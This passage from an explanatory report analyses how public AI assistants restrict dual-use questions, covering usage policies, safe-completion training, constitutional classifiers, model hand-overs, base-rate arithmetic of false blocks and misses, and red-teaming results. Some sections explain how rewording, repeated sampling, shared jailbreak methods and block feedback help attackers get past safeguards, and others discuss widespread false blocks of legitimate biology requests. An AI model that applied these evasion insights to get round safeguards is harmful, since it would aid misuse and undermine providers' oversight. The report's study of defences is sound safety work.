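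Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tried to separate these explanations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis that SecureBio and the research organisation RAND published in November 2026. They looked at a step in which participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a list, a computer task that requires no manual skill. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so poor bench work looked like the main obstacle.

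But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong pieces. Using the participants' notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 used wrong pieces in their final attempt, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 41% rather than the 21% that the original count implied. If the other 31 were equally skilled in the lab, correct advice could have raised the number of successes from 12 to about 25. They may well have been less skilled, since the people who noticed bad advice were probably stronger students.

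Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle poorly written prompts better. They expect a future trial could find greater uplift. Their prediction is reasonable, but it is based on the quality of the models' advice rather than on how people perform in the lab with the new models.

Other recent studies tested the models without novices, with mixed results. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. After the model saw some error messages and corrected its code, the assembly worked in all three attempts. Manual skill may become less of an obstacle for anyone who has such a robot. In RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on specialist design software, a route to misuse that the novice trial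 did not cover. Many of the models scored around 80% when asked to name a suitable tool for a given function. They did worse when the question described a realistic project, and most could not operate the tools with perfect consistency.

AI agents still seem weak at judging what to do next. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built *LabBench* from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. An agent received the records that a laboratory had at the time and had to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The benchmark comes from a small company, each agent was run once per task, and the grading treats the laboratory's own decision as the right answer, although another choice might sometimes have been as good. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed. An expert could supply such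 hints but a novice probably could not, so models like these may currently help trained people more than beginners.

### How developers judge the risk

AI companies have acted without waiting for a trial to demonstrate uplift. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in biology in July 2025. Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones. By September 2026 it was treating only CB-1 as reached.

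These ratings are compatible with the trial's result because the two concern different questions. Hong and colleagues looked for evidence that the models helped novices and did not find enough. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. An interval from 0.74 to 2.62 neither establishes uplift nor rules it out. Taking precautions under that uncertainty makes sense if a missed danger could kill very large numbers of people and an unnecessary safeguard mostly inconveniences biologists.

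The ratings still depend heavily on the companies' own tests. Zhang and colleagues mention that Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, and that earlier uplift studies had extremely small samples, such as eight to ten people. Companies also have commercial reasons both to make their models sound powerful and to avoid ratings that would require them to turn customers away.

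The recipe for a known weapon (CB-1) may be in a library, so a provider can at least argue about how much its model adds. The argument from public availability fails at step 1 for a novel weapon (CB-2), because no library has the recipe. For known weapons, the companies have said both that they cannot rule out dangerous help from their models and that their chatbots' answers do not enable real-world harm. Those statements are easiest to reconcile if the safeguards between the model and the public block the answers that would enable harm.

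## How public assistants restrict questions

Public assistants have layers of safeguards, and a question can pass through all of them within seconds. Suppose someone asks how much digoxin it takes to poison an adult, and what the first signs are. Digoxin is a heart medicine whose harmful dose is not far above its effective dose. A nurse might ask to catch an overdose early, a novelist to get a plot right, and a poisoner to plan a murder. A question that people have both legitimate and malicious reasons to ask is called a dual-use question.

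### Rules about use

Public assistants have usage policies that apply before anyone asks a question. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid people to use its services for violence, weapons development, malicious cyber activity or getting around its safeguards, among other things. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, and is more detailed. For example, it bans altering a biological agent to make it deadlier or harder to detect.

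Both documents mostly regulate what people do with the model rather than the particular questions they ask. The poisoner and the nurse sent the same words, but only the poisoner violates the policies. Similarly, Anthropic allows searching a computer system for weaknesses only with the owner's authorisation, but a request to find them may contain no evidence of whether the owner has given it.

Some of Anthropic's rules apply only after the model has answered. If a hospital's software uses Claude to recommend a patient's dose of digoxin, a qualified person must review the recommendation before anyone relies on it. That person is a little like an oracle's operator, but the hospital appoints them, and Anthropic has to trust that it has done so. General information about how a drug works doesn't need this review.

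According to its policy changelog, OpenAI once required developers to submit applications built on its models for advance review. In February 2021 it clarified that it did not permit tweet generators. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval. On 9 November 2022 it dropped the requirement to register applications and said it would instead monitor for violations, using automated and manual methods. ChatGPT launched later that month. OpenAI still requires prior approval for a few uses, such as law enforcement and national security, and grants some partners exceptions case by case.

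### Refusals learned in training

A written policy cannot stop a model from answering, so providers also train it to decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used to do this. The model learned to judge the apparent intent of a request, then either comply fully or refuse outright. A user could therefore get around a refusal by rewording the request. The paper gives two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how to".

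OpenAI introduced its replacement, called safe completion, with GPT-5. This method grades the model's answer instead of the asker's presumed intent. The model learns to choose among three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative. Replies should avoid "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. For example, a question about how car thieves work should get a broad overview of well-known methods.

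Training rewards the model according to the formula r = h × s, where h is a score for helpfulness and s a score for safety, each between 0 and 1. The following scores for the digoxin question are invented. A complete poisoning plan gets a reward of 0, however useful it is, because its safety score is 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that describes the warning signs, explains how doctors monitor the drug and says when to call for help might get 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it.

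Because the formula multiplies the two scores, it does not set an absolute limit. A reply that breaks the policy slightly, with a safety score of 0.7 and a helpfulness score of 0.9, would earn 0.63 and beat the fully compliant one. Whether this happens in practice depends on how harshly the graders mark small violations.

The method still takes intent into account. If a user clearly states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else. A poisoner who doesn't mention his plan, however, gets the same reply as a nurse who asks the same question.

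Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's traffic, with another model grading the replies. GPT-5 gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. But GPT-5 was also newer and stronger, so a better comparison used two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other model's in 30%. The gain in helpfulness is well supported, at least by OpenAI's own tests, but the method's gain in safety looks small.

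GPT-5's remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's, though again the two models differ in more than their safety training.

Other researchers have kept the older line between questions a model answers and questions it refuses, but have tried to make the refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model as it writes, so that it still refuses but explains why and offers constructive alternatives.

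### Classifiers trained from written rules

Trained refusals come from the same model that the user is trying to influence, and jailbreaks exploit this. Classifiers add a check that does not depend on whether the model refuses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's plainer account of the same work, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of a constitution that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

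Sharma and colleagues print a sample set of rules for chemical weapons. The forbidden topics include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production, while the permitted topics include listing common medications and explaining school chemistry. The permitted topics matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples might block anything that mentioned a chemical.

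To build classifiers from the list, the researchers had a language model without safety training write many examples of permitted and prohibited questions and answers. They translated and paraphrased these, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the results. When a new danger appears, they can add a rule and repeat the process, which is quicker than collecting real requests for help with it.

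These lists can become long. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes one for harassment that runs to more than 300 lines, with each rule included because some borderline case would be unresolved without it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier whose parameters anyone can download, has a constitution that names legitimate contexts to protect, such as journalism, victim support and historical discussion. A novelist's research could perhaps be added to such a list, but a poisoner could then qualify by claiming to be writing a novel.

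In the original design, one classifier scored the question and another scored the answer. After every token (a word or part of a word), the answer classifier re-estimated how likely the whole answer was to be harmful, and it stopped the text once the score passed a threshold. It could not withdraw text the user had already seen, so it had to predict whether the answer would become harmful.

Scoring questions and answers separately was a weakness, because an answer can look harmless without its question. The system in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* therefore checks them together, in two stages. A probe, a very small classifier that reuses calculations the model has already made, screens every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier that needs more computation, so a false alarm from the probe leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Anthropic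 says the system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

### A block, a partial answer or a weaker model

If no layer flags a question, the asker gets a full answer. If only the model's own training restricts it, the answer may be partial. When a classifier flags a question, the result depends on the provider and the topic. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which Anthropic considers far more capable than anything it had previously released to the public, usually hand the request to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology requests go to Opus 5 and requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and a label showing which model answered. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company likewise sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model,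 to the less capable GPT-5.2.

Some requests are blocked outright instead of being passed to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 and 5.5 treat any attempt to extract their internal reasoning this way. The weaker model also has its own safeguards and may refuse the requests it receives. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes classifier blocks from refusals by the model itself. Developers can see which classifier blocked a request, which helps honest ones fix the problem but also gives dishonest ones a clue about how to avoid the block.

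Handing a question to a weaker model limits the answerer's capability without restricting the topic. This makes sense for work that only the strongest model can do, such as designing a new molecule. It offers much less protection on the digoxin question, which a weaker model could presumably answer just as well. Any protection on questions about ordinary poisons has to come from the weaker model's refusals.

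It is also hard to predict whether Fable 5 would hand the digoxin question over at all. The question involves both toxicology, which Anthropic lists among the dual-use subjects that trigger a hand-over, and understanding symptoms, which it lists among the everyday health questions that should not trigger one. The classifier also checks files, search results and anything else the model receives, so a nurse who attached a toxicology paper might get a different result from one who did not.

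*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why Anthropic tolerates this uncertainty. Beneficial and harmful biology often require the same steps. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic therefore keeps a safety margin of requests that the classifier stops even though they are very probably innocent. At launch the margin included almost all of biology. In August 2026 the company rewrote the rules to describe benign uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut biology hand-overs by about 85% in its own tests.

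A blocked question is weak evidence about the user who asked it. Anthropic states in its policy that a block does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

### Restricting questions and restricting answers

A system can restrict questions by screening either what people ask or what the model replies, since a blocked reply leaves the question unanswered. In the oracle proposals, the nine-tenths vote screened questions, and the limit to a short list of replies screened answers.

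Screening questions prevents dangerous text from being written, but it requires guessing what the answer will contain, and an alarming question can have a harmless answer. Screening answers avoids this guesswork and makes it possible to allow only part of a reply, which screening questions cannot do.

Neither kind solves the dual-use problem. If the nurse, the novelist and the poisoner send identical words from similar accounts, the assistant cannot tell them apart, so all three get an answer the provider is willing to give the poisoner. This matters little to the novelist, whose readers will not check the dose, but the nurse may not get the one number she needed. Under the older method, both she and the poisoner might have got it.

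To do better, the provider needs information about who is asking, and both companies have begun to use some. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes refusing a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company judges to be higher risk. Anthropic is adding "account trust signals" to its safeguards. Both also relax certain refusals for people and organisations they have verified, as OpenAI does for approved security teams in its Daybreak programme. These measures give the provider some of the information that an oracle's owners would have about an operator.

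### Who writes the rules

*Thinking inside the box* proposes publishing every question and putting it to a vote. No provider could hold billions of votes a day, so OpenAI and Anthropic write rules for whole categories of question. They publish their usage policies but disclose less about the more detailed rules behind their classifiers, partly because those details would help people evade the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues published the constitutions for their research classifiers but, for security, left out some details of the method. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on its new biology rules but made the decision itself. Users who disagree with a rule can send feedback, and OpenAI's users can appeal against a penalty, but only after the rule has taken effect.

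Companies have experimented with giving the public more say in the rules for AI. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. OpenAI funded ten teams that year to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. These projects dealt mostly with a model's general behaviour and values. Members of the public would find it much harder to vote on where toxicology stops being everyday health advice, and to do so properly they might need to see the information the rule is meant to withhold.

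It matters who decides the rules because some of them also protect the companies. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' outputs to train substitutes for them, and Anthropic forbids training any AI model on its outputs without permission. Fable 5's classifiers also stop certain requests about building advanced language models. OpenAI argues that a model trained on another's outputs can acquire the other model's abilities without its safeguards. This is a real concern, but the rule would be commercially useful even if the argument were false. Users of a public assistant have no power comparable to the oracle team's vote to limit what its provider does.

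### Six conditions for question restriction

A poisoner whose question gets a refusal has several options. He can hide what he is asking for, attack the safeguard, split the question into innocent parts, keep trying under new accounts, or ask a different machine. Meanwhile, everyone else bears the cost of the safeguard's mistakes. For question restriction to work, six conditions therefore have to hold:

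1. Somebody, or some piece of software, can recognise harmful questions.
2. The errors, both false blocks and misses, are tolerable at the real volume of questions.
3. The screen holds against people who are trying to get past it.
4. Askers cannot assemble a refused answer from permitted ones.
5. Those in charge can hold askers to account.
6. No equally good answerer is available without the restriction.

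A screen that only delays most poisoners still has some value, and how much failure is acceptable depends on the harm. A provider might tolerate a few leaked answers about digoxin, which can kill one person at a time, but not about a pathogen that spreads.

A small vetted team meets most of the conditions by design. Its supervisor can recognise a suspicious question more easily because he can ask the nurse why she wants to know and call the ward to check. He may still miss a danger that only the machine could predict. Because the team handles only a few questions a week, it can discuss and correct a wrongful rejection, and study each approval closely enough to make misses rare.

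Vetting keeps most attackers from using the oracle. An attacker who passed vetting could not try a thousand wordings in an afternoon, because each would need days of review and the agreement of colleagues. These colleagues see every question, so they have a fair chance of noticing when several harmless questions could together produce a harmful answer. They also know the operator's name and employer, so an operator who misuses an answer can be dismissed or prosecuted.

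The sixth condition depends on what people outside the team do. Vetting operators carefully doesn't stop a rival from building an equally capable oracle and letting anyone use it. This problem was mostly irrelevant to the early proposals because they described a machine with no equal. A public assistant has competitors from the day it launches, and the answer to a question as ordinary as the one about digoxin is also in the reference books on a hospital ward.

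## The arithmetic of refusing one query at a time

Four numbers determine how many mistakes a provider's safeguards make in a day. N is the number of questions people ask, and b is the share of those questions that are harmful. The miss rate, m, is the share of harmful questions that get an answer. The false-block rate, f, is the share of legitimate questions that the safeguards stop. It follows that:

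- misses = N × b × m
- false blocks = N × (1 − b) × f
- share of blocks that are correct = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The last formula divides the harmful questions that the safeguards stop by all the questions they stop.

Digital Trends reported that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. Suppose, using rates invented for illustration, that one message in a million is harmful, and that the safeguards miss 1% of harmful messages and block 0.1% of legitimate ones. Each day, the safeguards would miss 25 of the 2,500 harmful messages and block the other 2,475. They would also block about 2.5 million legitimate messages, so only about one block in a thousand would be correct.

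Such safeguards would correctly handle 99% of harmful questions and 99.9% of legitimate ones. Most of the questions they blocked would still be legitimate, because legitimate questions outnumber harmful ones by a million to one. Doctors face the same base-rate problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. The table keeps the miss rate at 1% and varies the other two rates.

| Harmful share (b) | False-block rate (f) | Misses a day | False blocks a day | Share of blocks that are correct |
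|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 25 | 2.5 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 25 | 25,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2,500 | 2.5 million | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001% | 2,500 | 25,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 25,000 | 2.5 million | 50% |

When harmful questions are rare, the share of blocks that are correct depends almost entirely on the ratio of b to f, and is about half when the two are equal. Reducing m barely changes this share. In the first row, cutting the miss rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce misses from 25 a day to two or three, but still only one block in a thousand would be correct.

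With a given classifier, a provider can usually reduce misses only by accepting more false blocks. When Sharma and colleagues set up their 2025 classifiers, they capped the false-block rate for several sets of questions, then looked for the settings that caught the most jailbreaks. Anthropic faced the same trade-off in June 2026, after Amazon researchers bypassed Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier stops the researchers' method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

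### The same rates in a small team

Suppose a team of operators asks its oracle 200 questions a day, far more than the voting procedure in the early proposals would allow. At the same invented rates, the team would have one harmless question blocked every five days. It would ask a harmful question about once in 14 years, and one would go unblocked about once in 1,400 years.

One in a thousand blocks would still be correct, because that share does not depend on N. But with one block every five days, the team could spend an afternoon discussing each. It could also read every question, which at a minute each would take one person three hours and 20 minutes a day. Reading ChatGPT's traffic at the same rate would take 5.2 million reviewers.

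A provider could ask people to read only the blocked messages. In the first example, that would take about 5,200 reviewers, which a large company could perhaps afford. Many would probably stop paying close attention, because each would read 480 messages a day and find a harmful one about every two days. They would also never see the 25 harmful questions that got through.

Providers therefore use software for the second check too, as in Anthropic's two-stage classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a version whose first stage passed about 10% of traffic to the second. At ChatGPT's volume, that would be 250 million messages a day. The second stage clears many false alarms, but it can also let through a harmful question that the first stage caught.

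### Published false-block rates

Anthropic has measured its weapons classifiers on real traffic. Sharma and colleagues tested the 2025 version on 5,000 conversations from free and paying users of Claude and found that it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer system, measured by having it score live traffic without blocking anything.

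At 2.5 billion messages a day, those rates would mean 9.5 million and 1.25 million blocks a day. The comparison is rough because Claude and ChatGPT have different users and a conversation can contain many messages. The 0.05% includes any correct flags, so the false-block rate was at most 0.05%. The lower rate is a large improvement, but if one question in a million is harmful, about 499 of every 500 blocks would still be wrong.

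Broader safeguards inconvenience users more. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reported that, by Anthropic's account, the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch. If a session contained 20 questions, each with the same independent chance of triggering the safeguards, a 5% session rate would mean they triggered on about 0.26% of questions. Most of these requests went to a weaker model, so each mistake probably inconvenienced the user less than a refusal would have.

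False blocks can also be spread unevenly across users, which an average doesn't show. A false-block rate of 0.05% could mean that every user has one question in 2,000 wrongly blocked, or that one user in 2,000 can hardly use the assistant at all. Weapons classifiers are closer to the second case, because their mistakes mainly affect people who work in chemistry and biology.

### Harmful answers in real conversations

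Providers rarely publish miss rates for ordinary traffic, but OpenAI has published related figures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade replies in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. In March 2026, 15.9 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 complied with a request about violent harm or related crime, and another 11.4 complied with a request about illegal conduct without direct violence.

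At 2.5 billion replies a day, the rate for violent wrongdoing would give about 400,000 harmful answers, compared with 25 in the invented example. But this category is much broader than weapons of mass destruction, and many of the answers may have been minor. The sample covered only the "Thinking" versions of the models and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the total is a rough guide.

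These rates correspond to b × m, the share of all questions that are harmful and get harmful answers. They do not measure how well the safeguards work. A rate of 15.9 in 100,000 could result if about 1.6% of questions were harmful and the model answered 1% of them, or if about 0.03% were harmful and it answered half. A provider needs a separate estimate of b to tell these cases apart.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that autumn, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. The company also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent.

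OpenAI says these initial estimates may change materially because of the base-rate problem: if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged two in every 10,000 ordinary messages, those false positives would make up two-fifths of the 0.05% estimate.

Taken at face value, 0.05% is 500 times the harmful share in the first example. At that share, about one in three alarms from a detector with a 1% miss rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would be correct. A false alarm also does less damage here, because the assistant can respond with concern and a helpline number instead of refusing to talk.

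Combining OpenAI's two sets of figures gives a very rough miss rate. From August to November 2025, Williams and colleagues counted 5.6 unsafe GPT-5 replies about self-harm per 100,000. If 50 messages in 100,000 showed signs of suicidal thinking, about one such message in nine got an unsafe reply. The real figure could be several times higher or lower, because the two counts use different definitions and cover different parts of ChatGPT's traffic. Experts also do not fully agree on which replies are unsafe. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

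### Asking again

The analysis so far has assumed that each harmful question is asked only once, but a person who is refused can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1% and k = 100, that is about 63%. The same calculation showed earlier how a hundred people with access to an oracle could make its release likely, but here one person can make all hundred attempts in an afternoon.

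Repeating a harmful question can work because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small open-weight models without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When it gave 10,000 replies to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

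These results probably overstate the danger. Another model labeled the replies as harmful or harmless. If it mislabeled just one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of the questions would have at least one reply labeled harmful among their 10,000, even if every reply were harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. The tested models also ran without separate classifiers, and few attackers would read 10,000 replies to find a useful one.

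Real attempts are rarely independent. A classifier that scores only the question will normally give the same wording the same score every time, so a hundred identical attempts are no more likely to get past it than one. Rewording can help an attacker far more than the formula suggests. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 versions of each of 309 harmful questions, with the same meaning. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the chance that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the most successful new version.

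Suppose an attacker can ask that question 100 times. Repeating the original wording would succeed in about one in 11,000 sets of 100 tries. Trying each of the 25 new versions four times would succeed at least 57% of the time, even if 24 of them never worked. An average value of p would hide this difference.

Independence fails most seriously between people. If one person finds a wording or technique that works and posts it online, others can copy it. In the first example, if a tenth of harmful askers learn a method that works 90% of the time, while the rest still succeed 1% of the time, the miss rate rises from 1% to 9.9%, and the misses from 25 a day to almost 250. Harmful questions may also become more common, because people who had given up try again.

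With 2,500 harmful queries a day, an average miss rate of 1% could mean 25 misses every day, or none for 99 days and 2,500 on the hundredth if attackers share a method that works. A provider that blocks the method blocks it for everyone at once. The harm a method does depends largely on whether the provider or the attackers find it first.

A new model can also change the rate without any attack. Williams and colleagues found that hateful replies rose from 11.4 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 38.0 with GPT-5.1, then fell to 17.8 with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 still produced more hateful replies than GPT-5 when they gave it conversations that people had begun with GPT-5, so the rise did not come only from a change in what people asked.

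### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A provider wants to find rare failures before releasing a model, but a test of 1,000 questions will usually miss one that happens once in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to extrapolate from small tests to much larger numbers of questions.

A question's elicitation probability is the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model might refuse a question throughout a test and still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering it. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for every test question and study how the highest values rise as the number of questions grows.

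Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider tests 1,000 questions. The riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities of at least one in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. Making the group ten times as rare divides the exponent by 1.5, from 6 to 4, and the method projects that each further tenfold step will do the same. The riskiest of 10,000 questions should then have an exponent of about 2.7, or a 0.2% chance of a bad reply, and the riskiest of 100,000 should have one of about 1.8, or a 1.7% chance. The provider would expect that last question to draw a bad reply about once in 60 tries, although its test might not have produced any.

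The projection comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, it predicts that the score −log(−log p) for the riskiest of n questions rises in a straight line with log n. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written questions for each. When it used a test of 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve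 to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a provider to release a model it should have held back.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad reply to n different questions, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the repetition formula with a separate probability for each question. They found that the total risk could be high even when no single question was likely to draw a bad reply. Their forecasts of the total risk from 1,000 test questions were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

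The method has not been tested anywhere near the scale of a public assistant. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000, but forecasting one day of ChatGPT's traffic from 1,000 test questions would require a factor of 2.5 million. Jones and colleagues think the forecasts could extend that far, but checking them would require millions or billions of test questions. Most of their experiments also measured the probability of one particular sentence of instructions, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same help. The test questions also came from the same source as the questions they were meant to predict, whereas real attackers adapt to each refusal.

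Later work has improved parts of this. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful reply, not just of one particular sentence. They alter a copy of the model to give harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain reply, each occurrence of that reply counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. This method takes 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's parameters. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another way to estimate single probabilities and suggests using the results in Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

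Finding out what a rare failure looks like is even harder. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested methods for training a model to produce examples of its own rare behaviours. None of the earlier training methods did better than sampling until enough real examples turned up and then training the model on those. That approach becomes impractical when a behaviour is very rare.

Williams and colleagues instead avoided artificial questions by replaying real conversations from an older ChatGPT model and having the new model write the next reply. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the kinds that OpenAI's usual tests also covered, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for those tests. But its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, and it can easily miss very rare failures. A failure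 that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. If it happened once in 10 million messages, ChatGPT's users would encounter it about 250 times a day.

### How much harm a miss does

At this volume, any realistic miss rate lets some harmful answers through. That means question restriction has failed only if no miss is acceptable. The expected harm in a day is N × b × m × u × s, where u is the chance that the asker uses the answer successfully and s is the damage if they do, counting only damage they could not have done without the assistant.

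Suppose an assistant gives 25 harmful answers a day about petty fraud, one in ten leads to a successful fraud, and each fraud costs the victim $500. The expected loss is $1,250 a day, spread over two or three victims. Now suppose the 25 answers are about a weapon that could kill a million people, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of leading to an attack. The expected toll is 2.5 deaths a day, or more than 900 a year. These figures are invented, but they show how the same miss rate can be tolerable for fraud and intolerable for weapons.

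In the weapons example, almost every year would pass without deaths, because the average comes from one catastrophe about every 1,100 years. A long period without deaths would therefore be weak evidence that the miss rate was low enough.

The same reasoning applies to wrongful blocks. The safeguards in the first example stop about 1,010 legitimate questions for every harmful one. If each wrongful block wastes a dollar's worth of somebody's time, stopping one harmful answer costs $1,010. That is far too much to prevent a fraud with an expected loss of $50, but cheap for preventing a tenth of an expected death. But fraud is presumably more common than weapons-building. If one question in a thousand sought help with fraud, the safeguards would block about one legitimate question for each harmful one, and preventing an expected loss of $50 would cost about a dollar.

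A screen can be worth having even if nearly all its blocks are mistakes, provided the rare correct block prevents enough harm. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It said that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Biologists bore most of the burden of that decision, while everyone else got the model sooner.

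Misses also differ in how much they give an attacker. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people can get it. A jailbreak that needs hours of skilled work and yields only what a weaker model would have provided scores low on at least two of these. One that works on the first try, for many tasks, and is already circulating online would be an emergency even if only a few people had used it.

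The least certain figures in the calculation are u and s. A provider can learn something about m by paying people to attack its safeguards, but nobody can run a comparable test of how many strangers would use a weapon recipe if they had one.

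## How refusals hold up against jailbreaks

Providers and governments pay people to attack safeguards, a practice called red-teaming, and publish some of the results. These results use three measures: the share of attempts that get a harmful answer, the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, and the quality of the answers it produces. A safeguard can look strong on one measure and weak on another.

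### The share of attempts that succeed

Sharma and colleagues sent 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that adding classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. About 440 attempts still succeeded, and an attacker needs only one, which can be reused.

The share also depends on who wrote the attempts and when. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of attacks can account for part of such a gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes a fixed set of attacks designed to defeat earlier models, so those models were expected to score worse. Half of the attacks came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, so familiarity with the attacker does not fully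 explain Astra's high score.

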